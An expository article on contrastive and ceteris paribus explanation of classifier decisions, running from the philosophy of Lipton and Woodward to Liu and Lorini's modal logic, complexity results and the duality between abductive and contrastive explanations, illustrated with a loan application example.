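# Ceteris paribus and counterfactual comparison in explanations of classifier decisions

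## What does it mean to explain a decision by comparison?

A classifier is a system that takes a description of a case and assigns the case to one of a fixed set of classes. Banks, for example, use classifiers to sort loan applications. The description consists of features, such as income or age, each of which has a value. A description with a value for every feature is an instance, and the class that the classifier assigns to it is the decision. A common way to explain a decision is to compare the actual instance with a version in which some features are changed and the rest are kept the same, and see whether the decision changes. Economists and philosophers call this reasoning *ceteris paribus*, Latin for "all other things equal". Research on explainable artificial intelligence, which tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people, relies on it heavily.

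### Alice's loan application

Liu and Lorini (2021) illustrate the idea in *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems* with a loan applicant called Alice. She is employed, is not male, owns no property and lives in the city centre. The classifier accepts applicants who are employed and are also male or property owners (or both), so it rejects Alice. Address does not affect the outcome, so a table of eight rows can show the classifier's whole behaviour.

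| Employed | Male | Owner | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | accepted |
| yes | yes | no | accepted |
| yes | no | yes | accepted |
| yes | no | no | rejected (Alice) |
| no | yes | yes | rejected |
| no | yes | no | rejected |
| no | no | yes | rejected |
| no | no | no | rejected |

Four yes-or-no features give sixteen possible instances. Each row of the table covers two of them, one with an address in the city centre and one without. Real credit models have more features and rules that are much harder to read, but this classifier is small enough that a reader can check any claim about Alice's rejection against the table.

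### The hidden "rather than"

Many philosophers and psychologists think that the question "Why did the bank reject Alice?" concerns two events, the rejection and an alternative that never happened. The psychologist Denis Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, held that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than". To answer one, people compare the case where the event happened with a contrast case where it did not. They treat what the two cases share as background and pick out the factor that differs as "the" explanation.

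Hilton's example is the question of why the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Japan in 1945. If the implied alternative is beating Japan by conventional means, the answer concerns the deaths that an island-by-island campaign would have caused. If the implied alternative is bombing North Korea in 1951, the answer might be that the United States had no nuclear retaliation to fear in 1945. War with Japan was a necessary condition of the bombing, but it doesn't explain why the United States used the bomb rather than conventional means, since the two countries would have been at war either way.

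In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton considered several proposals for what an explanation by comparison must say about the alternative. He called the event that happened the fact and the alternative the foil. One proposal is to explain the fact on its own and then point out that it ruled out the foil. This fails because fact and foil are often compatible. For example, Smith contracted paresis, a partial paralysis that can follow untreated syphilis, and Jones did not, but Smith's illness did not prevent Jones from getting it too.

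David Lewis made a better proposal in *Causal Explanation*, where he held that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. For contrastive questions, he asked for a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil. For example, Lewis went to Monash University rather than to Oxford in 1979 because Monash had invited him. Lipton objected that if Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, since it would not have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would no longer explain the choice.

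Lipton's own requirement is now known as the Difference Condition, and a later formal model, *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), builds on it under that name. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the causal history of the case where Q failed to happen. Smith's syphilis explains why he and not Jones fell ill if Jones never had syphilis, but not if Jones had it too. Lipton took the pattern from John Stuart Mill's method of difference, a rule for experiments. When two instances share every possible cause except one, and the effect occurs only where that one is present, Mill concludes that it is a cause.

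Alice can apply the condition by comparing herself with Bob, an employed man who also rents in the city centre and who got his loan. The only difference is gender, so gender explains why the bank turned her down and not him. If she compares herself with Carol, an employed woman who owns a flat in the centre and got her loan, the only difference is ownership, so ownership is the explanation. Both answers are correct, and they differ because each foil holds different features constant. Lipton thought much of the point of asking a contrastive question was to hold constant whatever the fact and foil have in common, including similarities the questioner has never noticed.

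Unless something is fixed in this way, the question is badly underspecified. On Lipton's analysis, asking why the bank rejected Alice rather than accepting her means asking what would have been different earlier if the outcome had been different. The table doesn't show whether Alice would have been a man, an owner, or both if the bank had accepted her. The forward question is much easier to answer. The third row shows that the bank would have accepted Alice if she had owned her flat and everything else had stayed the same.

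Lipton admitted that his condition was too simple. One of the problems he left open, which also matters for classifiers, is what to cite when fact and foil differ in several ways at once. An employed man who owns his flat differs from Alice in both gender and ownership, and either difference alone would have got her the loan, so citing both overstates what had to change. Definitions of explanation for classifiers usually deal with this by requiring a smallest set of changes.

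### From philosophy to AI

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Tim Miller (2017) argues that computer scientists should take this literature seriously. He surveyed more than 250 social science publications and objected that most work in explainable AI relied on the researchers' own intuitions about what a good explanation is. His first finding is that explanations are contrastive. He illustrates this with an imaginary program that labels pictures of arthropods. If a user asks why the program labelled an image as a spider instead of a beetle, it need only cite the eight legs, since beetles have six. It can omit eyes, wings and stingers, whereas a complete explanation of the label would have to list every cause.

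Contrastive answers take less work to produce and are easier to understand. Miller adds that contrastive questions are useful in practice because a person who names a foil, the alternative they are comparing the decision with, shows which part of the model they do not understand. He also noticed that most existing systems accepted contrastive questions but did not look for the difference between the two cases.

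People tend to leave the foil unspoken. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" can mean why she opened it rather than leaving it closed, rather than opening the window, or rather than letting Michael do it. "Because she was hot" answers the first question but doesn't help somebody wondering why she did not turn on the air conditioning. An AI system has to ask for the foil or guess it. Having only two classes partly solves this problem, since the only alternative to rejection is acceptance. But Miller repeats Lipton's warning that explaining why P happened rather than simply not-P requires giving all the causes of P, and in Alice's case "accepted" covers six different instances. Her question becomes manageable once she also says what should stay the same.

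Some philosophers deny that every why-question has an implicit foil. Miller reports Van Bouwel and Weber's view that people often ask plain questions because they are curious how a fact came about, and reserve contrastive questions for facts that surprise them. The dispute matters little for someone in Alice's position, because she applied hoping for a different outcome, and that outcome is the foil.

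People still draw on Miller's survey when they build explanation systems. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) describes a program that schedules hospital nurses, with design principles taken from the survey. When a user questions an action, the program checks which staffing rules or nurses' preferences a schedule without that action would have violated.

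### Alice's two questions

In Liu and Lorini's example, Alice asks which of her features led to the decision and which changes would have made a difference. These questions call for different comparisons, even though they sound equivalent.

The answer to the first question, "what guarantees my rejection?", is that she is not male and owns no property. To check this, we keep those two values fixed and let everything else vary. Only the fourth and eighth rows fit, and both end in rejection, so no change to her job or address would have led to acceptance. Both values are needed in the answer because the classifier accepts some applicants who are not male and some who own no property.

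To answer "what would have changed it?", we vary one feature and keep everything else the same. Changing only Alice's gender or only her ownership leads to acceptance, but changing only her employment does not. Following the usage of their field, Liu and Lorini call an answer to the first question an abductive explanation and an answer to the second a contrastive explanation. Their use of "contrastive explanation" is narrower than Lipton's.

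Facts that guarantee a decision may not show how to change it. The same two facts would guarantee the rejection of an applicant who is like Alice but has no job, yet buying a flat would not get her the loan, because she would also need to find work. Lipton gives the example of a car that belches black smoke. A full deductive explanation would list conditions that together make the smoke inevitable, but many of them are also needed for the engine to run at all, so the owner would not know which to remove. The owner needs an explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally.

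The answer to the second question has the opposite weakness. Not being male does not guarantee the decision, as Carol's loan shows. It is sufficient only in combination with everything else about Alice. Lipton calls what a contrast supplies "sufficiency on the cheap", because the shared circumstances make up most of the sufficient condition and the explanation does not have to list them.

Three Latin phrases distinguish such comparisons. *Ceteris paribus* means that only the named features may change and every other feature keeps its value. For example, if Alice were male and the rest of her application stayed the same, the bank would accept her. *Selectis paribus*, "selected things equal", means the reverse, that the named features keep their values and every other feature may change. As long as Alice is not male and owns no property, the bank will reject her, whatever her employment and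 address. Liu and Lorini thank Giovanni Sartor for the distinction between these two. *Mutatis mutandis* means "with the necessary changes made", so changing one feature also changes whatever depends on it. If Alice bought a flat, and could afford one only in a distant town where she had no job, the bank would still reject her.

The last sentence contradicts the *ceteris paribus* verdict on ownership, though both are true of the same classifier. Asserting that sentence requires knowledge about housing and jobs that the table doesn't contain, because this knowledge concerns how Alice's life would change rather than how the classifier treats a changed form.

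### Interventions

Lipton gives part of the reason why altering an input can explain a decision. He regarded comparing two people as second best to comparing an instance with itself, in a situation as close as possible to the actual one but without the effect. *Inference to the Best Explanation* (Lipton, 2000) describes a historical case that comes close to this ideal. Ignaz Semmelweis, a nineteenth-century doctor, noticed that childbed fever struck almost entirely in the first of his hospital's two maternity wards. That contrast ruled out any cause common to both wards and led him to suspect the medical students, who examined women in the first ward straight after performing autopsies. He then had the students disinfect their hands and compared the first ward before and after the change.

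Woodward and Hitchcock (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part I*, built a general account of explanation around manipulations of this kind. They opposed the view, dominant for decades, that a successful explanation must appeal to a law of nature. In the companion paper, *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, Hitchcock and Woodward (2003) described a plant whose height is a simple weighted sum of the water and fertiliser it receives. The formula is far from a law, and it fails if someone gives the plant a season's water on the last day. But if it correctly gives the height the plant would have reached with somewhat more water or less fertiliser, it explains the plant's height, because it can be used to answer what they call "what-if-things-had-been-different questions".

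The imagined change has to be an intervention, meaning that it affects the outcome only through the variable in question. Watering the plant with a high-pressure hose that damages it does not qualify, because the damage also affects the outcome. The generalisation also has to hold under at least some interventions that would make the outcome different. Holding under changes in irrelevant circumstances is not enough, since any truth about the plant would still hold if the price of tea in China changed. Alice's address is irrelevant in the same way. The rule holds wherever she lives, and that does not explain why the bank rejected her.

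Liu and Lorini apply the account to classifiers with one adjustment. Woodward and Hitchcock require the generalisation linking causes to outcome to stay stable under intervention, whereas people in explainable AI ask whether the decision stays stable. The shift is reasonable because editing an application does not alter the classifier, so the generalisation holds automatically and only the decision needs examining. A decision that stays the same while other features vary answers Alice's first question, and one that flips answers her second.

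Classifiers suit this approach unusually well. As Liu and Lorini describe it, a classifier system has two layers, inputs and an output, with no intermediate variables that depend on the inputs and influence the result. Disputes about causal chains, or about distinguishing causes from mere correlations, therefore do not arise. A neural network does have internal layers, but this kind of explanation treats it only as a mapping from inputs to decisions. Editing one field of the input by itself meets the requirement for an intervention, because the edit can affect the decision only through that field.

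The foil is also easier to obtain with a classifier. Lipton's condition works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare, and he was unsure what to say about a thermometer whose mercury rose rather than fell, since there is no second thermometer. A classifier's decision about Alice can be compared with an alternative without finding a second applicant like Bob, because anyone who can run the classifier can change one value in Alice's application and compute what it would have decided. The result is a fact about the classifier and requires no guesswork about Alice.

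Lorini (2022), in *Non-Classical Logics for Explanations in AI Systems*, shows this by writing out another loan classifier in full. It has three features: a permanent job, a monthly salary above 3,000 euros, and EU citizenship. Comparing two of the eight rows shows that an applicant with only the salary is refused, and that adding citizenship alone changes the decision to acceptance. Complete tables soon become impractical, since thirty yes-or-no features give more than a billion instances. The classifier can still compute the decision for each one, but finding the few comparisons that explain a given decision takes logic or search.

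## How does modal logic express "all else equal"?

Each of Alice's two questions is about many applications at once. Propositional logic can express the bank's rule, "employed, and male or an owner", using "and", "or" and "not", and the rule is true or false of one application at a time. But the claim that two of her features guarantee the rejection is about every application that shares those features. Modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, has operators for such claims. "Necessarily φ" is true in a situation if φ is true in every situation that counts as possible from there. To express "all else equal", we count a situation as possible only if it agrees with the actual one on everything that should stay fixed.

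### From preferences to classifiers

The idea comes from the study of preference. In 1963 the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright published a logic of preference with a rule called amplification. Under this rule, someone who prefers a raincoat to an umbrella must prefer it whether or not she has her boots, and the same holds for any other circumstance the preference doesn't mention. She may still prefer an umbrella with boots to a raincoat without them, because that comparison changes two things at once.

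Von Wright gave rules for rewriting sentences about preferences but said little about what makes them true. Van Benthem, Girard and Roy (2009) supplied that account decades later in *Everything Else Being Equal*. Following Doyle and Wellman, they sort all possible situations into classes whose members agree on everything held equal, and they compare situations only within a class. In the raincoat example, there is one class with boots and one without, and the raincoat is preferred in both.

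People also use *ceteris paribus* more loosely, to mean "all other things being normal". Van Benthem and colleagues give the example of a person who prefers red wine to white unless she is eating fish. On the looser reading, she has a general preference for red wine, and eating fish is an abnormal circumstance that overrides it. On the strict reading, she has no *ceteris paribus* preference for red wine, because she prefers white when both options come with fish. The looser reading requires someone to decide which circumstances are normal, but comparing a classifier's inputs requires only the strict one.

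The reconstruction also showed that if each preference holds equal whatever it does not mention, a person can prefer B to A and C to B without preferring C to A, because the three comparisons hold different things equal. This cannot happen when all three hold the same list of things equal, so van Benthem and colleagues write that list into the operator. They could then define a Nash equilibrium, for instance, as a state of a game in which no player would do better by changing her own strategy while everyone else's stayed the same. According to *Preference Logic* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *ceteris paribus* preferences also underlie CP-nets, a framework for representing preferences concisely in AI systems.

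Grossi, Lorini and Schwarzentruber (2015) later dropped the preferences and kept only the part that holds things equal, in *The Ceteris Paribus Structure of Logics of Game Forms*. Their operator [X] takes a finite set X of elementary facts, and they used it to show that several rival logics of action share a common core. If X consists of the facts that fix a group's moves, [X]φ means that these moves ensure φ whatever the other players do. If X fixes everybody else's moves, the operator ranges over the outcomes that the group could reach by acting differently. With features in place of players, the two cases correspond to Alice's questions about what guarantees her rejection and what would have changed it.

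### Classifier models

Liu and Lorini added decisions to this logic. Their binary-input classifier logic covered finitely many features in 2021, and the 2023 journal version allows infinitely many. Each feature has two possible values, but there may be more than two possible decisions.

A classifier model is a pair (S, f). S is a set of instances, and f is a function that gives each instance in S exactly one decision. An instance is the set of features that are true of it, so Alice is {employed, centre}. In the bank's model, S contains all sixteen instances.

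Formulas combine the names of features and decisions with "not", "and" and the operator [X], where X is a finite set of features. The clause for the operator is:

[X]φ is true at an instance s if and only if φ is true at every instance s′ in S such that s ∩ X = s′ ∩ X.

The condition on s′ means that s′ agrees with s on every feature in X. Features outside X may take any value. A companion operator, ⟨X⟩φ, requires only that φ be true at some such instance.

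The answer to Alice's question about what guarantees her rejection becomes

[male, owner] rejected

To evaluate the formula, we collect the instances that agree with Alice on gender and ownership. There are four, because employment (with or without a job) and address (inside or outside the centre) can vary. None of the four is male or an owner, so f rejects them all and the formula is true. Removing ownership from the brackets makes it false, because [male] rejected ranges over eight instances, including Carol, who got her loan.

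For the question about what would have changed the decision, consider

[employed, owner, centre] (male → accepted)

Now only gender can vary, which leaves two instances, Alice and a man with the same job, tenancy and address. The conditional "if male, then accepted" holds trivially at Alice because she is not male, and it holds at the man because he has a job and f accepts him. The formula is therefore true. The "if male" condition is essential because [X] always includes the actual instance. Without that condition, the formula would require f to accept Alice as she is.

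The same operator expresses both readings. [X] gives the *selectis paribus* reading, and [all features except X] gives the *ceteris paribus* reading for changes to X. If there are infinitely many features, the *ceteris paribus* reading cannot be written this way, because the brackets can hold only a finite list.

Empty brackets hold no features fixed, so [∅]φ means that φ is true at every instance in the model. Logicians call [∅] the universal modality. Adding features to the brackets never adds instances to check, so if φ is true at every instance that shares certain features with the actual one, it is still true at every instance that shares those features and more. When the brackets list all the features, the actual instance is the only one left to check.

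Liu and Lorini allow S to omit combinations of features that cannot occur, such as a pregnant man. These gaps make [X]φ easier to satisfy and ⟨X⟩φ harder, so a true [X]φ can be misleading. Suppose every flat in Alice's city centre is for rent only, and the modeller therefore removes all instances with both "owner" and "centre". Then no remaining instance differs from Alice in ownership alone. The formula [employed, male, centre] (owner → accepted) is still true, but only because there is no owner left to check, and it would also be true with "rejected" in place of "accepted". The corresponding formula with ⟨X⟩ is false, because no instance differing from Alice at most in ownership is accepted.

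A modeller can guard against this by requiring completeness. A model is X-complete if every combination of values for the features in X occurs in some instance. The language can express this condition with a formula that lists every combination, each preceded by ⟨∅⟩.

### The axioms

Liu and Lorini give a short list of axioms from which one can derive exactly the formulas that are true at every instance of every classifier model. The axioms for [∅] are those of S5, the standard logic of necessity in which every situation is possible from every other. One of them is that whatever is true at every instance is true at the actual one. Two more axioms together give each instance exactly one decision. A functionality axiom rules out two copies of the same instance with different decisions.

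The remaining axiom reduces every [X] to the universal modality. For [male, owner]φ it yields four conditionals joined by "and", one for each combination of gender and ownership. The conditional that matters for Alice is

(not male and not owner) → [∅] ((not male and not owner) → φ)

The outer condition identifies the actual instance's combination, and the inner condition restricts the universal claim to instances with that combination. The other three conditionals are trivially true at Alice because their outer conditions are false of her.

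The functionality axiom has to describe whole instances, so with infinitely many features it would be infinitely long. Liu and Lorini drop it and prove that the logic doesn't need it. Any formula mentions only finitely many features, so if two instances match on all of those but receive different decisions, we can always suppose that they differ in some feature the formula doesn't mention.

In most logics, a valid formula stays valid when another statement replaces one of its letters. Grossi and colleagues point out that this fails for [X]. If gender is fixed, whether the applicant is male cannot change, so "[male] male or [male] not male" is valid. But "[male] accepted or [male] not accepted" is false at Alice, because the bank accepts some women and rejects others.

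The same operators can express which features a decision depends on. A classifier is X-definite if any two instances that agree on X receive the same decision. To express this, one writes the following formula for each decision c:

[∅] ((c → [X] c) and (not c → [X] not c))

In words, at every instance, changing features outside X never changes whether the decision is c. The bank's classifier is definite with respect to employment, gender and ownership, since address does not affect the decision. It is not definite with respect to gender and ownership alone, because a man who rents gets a loan only if he has a job. Yet gender and ownership do guarantee the decision at Alice's instance. A guarantee at one instance is thus much weaker than dependence across the whole classifier.

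When there are infinitely many features, a classifier can make a decision that no finite set of feature values guarantees. Liu and Lorini describe a classifier that accepts the instance with every feature and rejects any instance that lacks exactly one. Fixing finitely many features doesn't guarantee acceptance, because an instance could still lack one of the others. The acceptance therefore has no abductive explanation (AXp), which is a minimal finite set of the instance's feature values that guarantees the decision.

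### How hard is the reasoning?

Logicians usually measure the difficulty of a logic by its satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether a given formula is true at some instance of some model. For example, a regulator who drafts several requirements for credit classifiers would want to know whether any classifier could meet them all. Liu and Lorini's results depend on the number of features and on which operators the formula may contain.

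| Operators allowed | Fixed, finite set of features | Infinitely many features |
|---|---|---|
| Only [∅] | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Every [X] | polynomial time | NEXPTIME-complete |

A polynomial-time method takes a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the formula's length. NP-complete problems, such as satisfiability in propositional logic, have no known polynomial-time method, but a proposed solution is quick to check. NEXPTIME-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time method, and even checking a solution can take exponentially long.

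The polynomial results are less useful than they look because the proof tries every classifier model in turn. This counts as polynomial time only because the number of models doesn't grow with the formula. With four features and two decisions, each of the sixteen instances is either missing, accepted or rejected, which makes 3¹⁶ models, or about 43 million. A fifth feature raises the figure to almost two quadrillion. Liu and Lorini believe their complexity results can be exploited in practice, but they plan to do this by translating formulas into propositional logic for SAT solvers, which are programs that search efficiently for satisfying assignments.

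Allowing every [X] makes the problem much harder, even though each [X] reduces to [∅], because the reduction can produce a very long formula. Lorini notes that the problem is NP-complete if [X] is only an abbreviation that has to be written out, and NEXPTIME-complete if it is a symbol of its own. Writing it out takes one conditional for every combination of values of the features in the brackets. In a model with thirty features, [male, owner] expands into four conditionals, whereas [all features except male], the *ceteris paribus* reading, expands into more than 500 million.

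Grossi and colleagues show that, for their logic without decisions, restricting the brackets makes the problem easier. It becomes NP-complete if the number of facts in any pair of brackets has a fixed limit. If, for any two bracketed lists in a formula, one contains the other, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which is between NP-complete and the unrestricted case.

Explaining a single decision is a different task, because the classifier and the instance are already given. Only one of the 500 million conditionals applies to Alice, so there is no need to write out the rest. Checking a formula against a given model takes time polynomial in the size of the model, but the model is the complete table, which is impractically long for thirty features.

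### What does the modal language add?

With finitely many features, propositional logic could in principle list every case. One can write the bank's rule as a formula and check that "not male and not owner" is incompatible with it. Much of the logical work on explaining classifiers therefore does without modal operators. Van Benthem and colleagues face the objection that their operators are also unnecessary, since they reduce to simpler ones when the list of what is held equal is finite. They reply that only the full notation makes this list explicit. This matters because arguments can go wrong when the list changes unnoticed, as with their chains of preferences.

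Liu and Lorini also give a philosophical reason for using the modal language. They quote James Woodward's remark that "invariance is a modal notion", meaning it concerns what would stay the same under hypothetical changes. This makes the language a natural choice, though not a necessary one.

A stronger reason is that a single modal formula can compare instances. "These two features guarantee the rejection" is a formula in the modal language, whereas in propositional logic it is a statement about formulas. One can therefore negate it, put it inside a larger formula or derive it from axioms. A single derivation then proves that a connection between two kinds of explanation holds for every classifier.

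The language also allows partial descriptions of a classifier. Propositional logic can describe a classifier in part too, if the decision gets its own letter, as in "if employed and an owner, then accepted". Liu and Lorini (2022), in *A Logic of "Black Box" Classifier Systems*, object that a propositional formula either expresses a classifier completely or doesn't express it at all, which is true if the formula has to stand for the whole classifier. But rules like the one above cannot express a relation between instances, for example that some two applicants who differ only in citizenship get different decisions. Such information matters when nobody outside the bank knows the whole rule.

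### Classifiers that are only partly known

Sometimes the classifier is known but the instance is only partly known. Liu and Lorini imagine an online system that receives an application from a woman who owns a flat in the city centre but forgot to say whether she has a job. They introduce an operator K for what the system knows, where Kφ is true if φ holds at every instance that matches the visible part of the application. K has the same truth clause as [X], with the visible features as X. The visible features don't determine the decision, but they do imply that the bank will accept her if she has a job.

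When the classifier is unknown, Liu and Lorini replace the single function f with a set Φ of candidates compatible with what a person knows. A formula's truth then depends on both a classifier and an instance, and there are two universal operators. □I ranges over all instances while keeping the classifier fixed, and □F ranges over all candidates while keeping the instance fixed. "□F rejected" therefore means that the person knows the decision is a rejection.

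Lorini illustrates this with his three-feature loan classifier. An applicant has the required salary but neither a permanent job nor EU citizenship, and the bank has refused him. He knows that a permanent job always secures the loan and that applicants with neither a permanent job nor the salary never get it. The only case he is unsure about is an EU citizen who has the salary but no permanent job. Two classifiers are therefore possible, one that grants the loan in that case and one that grants it only to applicants with a permanent job.

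If the bank looks only at the job, the AXp for refusing the applicant is that he has no permanent job. If it also accepts well-paid EU citizens, the AXp is that he has no permanent job and no EU citizenship. No AXp is correct under both candidates, so the applicant knows that the bank refused him but does not know what the AXp is. When a classifier has finitely many features and is fully known, every decision has at least one AXp. Liu and Lorini (2022), in *Logics for Binary-input Classifiers and Their Explanations*, compare this to Spinoza's principle that everything has a sufficient reason and show that the principle fails for black boxes.

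The failure is limited, because the applicant can still work out that having neither a permanent job nor EU citizenship guarantees the refusal under either candidate. He cannot know whether both facts are needed. More generally, anyone who knows a decision for certain has some list of feature values that guarantees it, even if only the complete list, and can drop values as long as the rest still guarantee the decision under every candidate.

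The result may still overstate what mattered, as another example from Liu and Lorini shows. A conference accepts a paper that is significant, original and anonymous but not clear. One candidate rule requires anonymity and either originality or clarity, and the other requires anonymity and significance. The only list that works under both rules names significance, originality and anonymity, although each rule needs only two of them.

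Lorini adds an operator for learning a fact about the classifier, which discards every candidate classifier that doesn't satisfy that fact. Suppose the refused applicant learns that for some applicants a change of citizenship alone would alter the decision. This rules out the candidate that depends only on the job. He now knows his AXp is that he lacks both a permanent job and EU citizenship, even though nobody has told him how the bank treats any particular applicant. The fact he learned is about pairs of instances, so it could not have been expressed with rules for single instances.

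Such sets of candidates clarify what a person can know, but they are far too large for a computer to go through. Four yes-or-no features and two decisions allow 65,536 different classifiers, and Alice's rejection alone rules out only half of them. The model also has no way to mark one remaining candidate as more probable than another. With infinitely many features, satisfiability for the black-box logic is in NEXPTIME, and Lorini listed its exact complexity as an open problem in 2022.

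### Legal precedents as a classifier

A court's past decisions also only partly determine a classifier. Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, treat the facts of a case as features and allow three outputs: the plaintiff wins, the defendant wins, or "?", which means the precedents permit either. Their work builds on the philosopher John Horty's theory of precedent, in which each fact, called a factor, favours one side.

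Their example concerns the misuse of trade secrets. In one precedent, the defendant had deceived the plaintiff, who had taken security measures. Two factors favoured the defendant: the information was obtainable elsewhere, and the plaintiff had disclosed it to outsiders. The court found for the plaintiff and gave the deception as its reason. In another, the defendant had bribed an employee, and the same two factors favoured the defendant. The court found for the defendant because of the disclosure.

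If a new case is like the deception case except that the plaintiff disclosed nothing, the plaintiff must win, because the new case is at least as strong as the old one. If the new case instead involves a bribe and a product that competitors could reverse-engineer, neither precedent settles it and the output is "?".

This is reasoning *a fortiori*, "with even stronger reason". It relaxes *ceteris paribus* by letting the other factors change, as long as any change favours the side that won. Liu and colleagues write this condition as a formula using [∅] and ⟨∅⟩, and add another that requires S to contain every combination of factors. They prove that a set of precedents is consistent if and only if some classifier model satisfies both formulas together with a translation of the precedents. A new ruling respects precedent if such a model still exists when the ruling is added. Checking this is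 a satisfiability problem of the kind the complexity results describe.

The translation also connects the reasons that judges give with the features that guarantee a decision. Deception alone does not guarantee that the plaintiff wins, because a later defendant might have a factor that was absent from the precedent. It does guarantee a win if the product could not be reverse-engineered, because reverse-engineerability is the only factor favoring the defendant that the court did not weigh. According to Liu and colleagues, a judge's reason is always part of a set of features that guarantees the decision, though not always a smallest such set, because judges may cite more than the outcome required.

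This depends on knowing in advance which outcome each factor favours. The bank's rule would meet this condition without the address, because being employed, male or an owner never counts against an applicant. Alice's rejection would then imply that a woman who rents and has no job would also be rejected. But a feature such as age may help an applicant up to a point and count against her after that. Rejecting her at one age would then not determine the decision for an otherwise identical applicant of a different age.

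## Which features guarantee a decision, and which could change it?

Alice's gender and her lack of property together guarantee her rejection, and changing either one alone would have reversed it. The same two features appear in both answers because, for any classifier and any instance, the complete list of answers to either question determines the complete list of answers to the other. Proving this requires exact definitions of both kinds of explanation.

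### Definitions

A prime implicant of a decision is a combination of feature values that guarantees the decision, but would no longer guarantee it if we dropped any of the values. Under the bank's rule, rejection has two prime implicants: "not employed" and "not male and not an owner". Acceptance also has two: "employed and male" and "employed and an owner". All four describe the classifier as a whole rather than a particular applicant.

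An AXp is a prime implicant that is true of the actual instance. Alice has a job, so only "not male and not an owner" qualifies. Writing s for the actual instance and f for the classifier, a set X of features is an AXp if it is a smallest set for which the following holds:

for every instance s′, if s′ agrees with s on X, then f(s′) = f(s).

Liu and Lorini express both the guarantee and the requirement that no value is superfluous with the operators [X] and ⟨X⟩. For Alice, their definition amounts to

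[male, owner] rejected and ⟨male⟩ accepted and ⟨owner⟩ accepted

The first part is the guarantee. The other two parts are that the bank accepts some applicant who shares her gender and some applicant who shares her ownership. We only need to try dropping one feature at a time, because if a set of fixed features doesn't guarantee the decision, fixing fewer of them won't either.

A CXp reverses the roles of the fixed and free features. A set Y is a CXp if it is a smallest set for which the following holds:

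there is an instance s′ that agrees with s on every feature outside Y, and f(s′) ≠ f(s).

An AXp is thus a claim about every instance of a certain kind, and a CXp is a claim that at least one exists. In the modal notation, gender is a CXp for Alice because

⟨employed, owner, centre⟩ accepted

is true. For a larger set, the definition adds that if we also fix any one member of the set, the decision can no longer change.

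Bob differs from Alice only in gender and Carol only in ownership, and the bank accepted both, so each of those features is a CXp by itself. There are no others, because any other CXp would have to consist of employment, address or both, and no change to those gets Alice the loan. An AXp must include gender, because otherwise Bob would be a counterexample to the guarantee, and ownership, because otherwise Carol would be. These two features are enough to guarantee the rejection, so they form her only AXp.

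An AXp is "smallest" only in the sense that no feature can be dropped from it, so one AXp may have more features than another. For example, if an applicant is like Alice but has no job, being unemployed guarantees her rejection, and so do her gender and lack of property together. Both are AXps, but the first has one feature and the second has two. Her CXps are the pair employment and gender, and the pair employment and ownership.

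### The duality

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) that each AXp is a minimal hitting set of the CXps, and vice versa. A hitting set shares at least one feature with every set in a collection, and it is minimal if removing any of its features would break this property. They derived the theorem from Raymond Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faulty systems, but it can be proved directly in a few lines.

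If a set X of features does not guarantee the decision, then some instance agrees with the actual one on X but receives a different decision. The two instances differ only outside X, so the features outside X can change the decision, and some CXp lies entirely among them. Conversely, if some CXp lies entirely outside X, then X does not guarantee the decision. So X guarantees the decision if and only if it shares a feature with every CXp. The AXps are the minimal sets that guarantee the decision, so they are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the CXps.

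Changing the features in a set Y can change the decision if and only if the features outside Y do not guarantee it. This holds exactly when every AXp contains at least one feature in Y.

Alice's CXps are {gender} and {ownership}. The only minimal set that shares a feature with both is {gender, ownership}, her AXp. Conversely, the minimal sets that share a feature with {gender, ownership} are {gender} and {ownership}. For the applicant without a job, the AXps {employment} and {gender, ownership} give the correct CXps, {employment, gender} and {employment, ownership}.

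The theorem implies that a feature is a CXp by itself exactly when it belongs to every AXp. It also implies that a feature appears in some AXp exactly when it appears in some CXp. Researchers call a feature relevant if it appears in at least one of these explanations, and irrelevant otherwise. Employment is irrelevant for Alice's application, even though the bank's rule mentions it, because no combination of changes needs to include her job to change the decision.

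The duality holds only if a CXp may lead to any other decision. Suppose the bank could also refer an application to a loan officer, and Alice asked why it rejected her rather than accepting her. A change that got her a referral would not answer her question. The theorem does not cover the answers to such questions, which Ignatiev and colleagues call targeted CXps. In *Why this and not that?*, Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) come closer to Lipton's idea of comparing a fact with a foil. They define explanations that compare causes of both outcomes, and one result is a version of the CXp that minimises the number of features.

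### Finding one explanation

To find an AXp, we can start with all features fixed and try freeing them one at a time. A feature stays free if the remaining fixed features still guarantee the decision, and otherwise we fix it again. To find a CXp, we start with all features free and try fixing them one at a time. A feature stays fixed if the decision can still change, and otherwise we free it again.

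At each step, both procedures use a solver to check whether some instance agrees with the actual one on the fixed features but gets a different decision. To set up this check, one writes the classifier as logical or arithmetical constraints, then adds the fixed values and the requirement that the decision differ. If all of these can hold together, the solver returns an instance that satisfies them. The table shows both procedures applied to Alice.

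| Feature tried | Looking for an AXp | Looking for a CXp |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | nobody who matches her on the rest gets a loan: free it | an employed applicant can get a loan: fix it |
| Gender | Bob gets a loan: keep it fixed | Carol gets a loan: fix it |
| Ownership | Carol gets a loan: keep it fixed | no employed woman who rents gets a loan: leave it free |
| Address | no woman who rents gets a loan: free it | Carol gets a loan: fix it |
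| Result | {gender, ownership} | {ownership} |

If we had tried ownership before gender, the CXp would have been {gender}. The order can also affect the length of the explanation. For the applicant without a job, trying to free employment first leads to the AXp with two features, although employment alone would have been enough.

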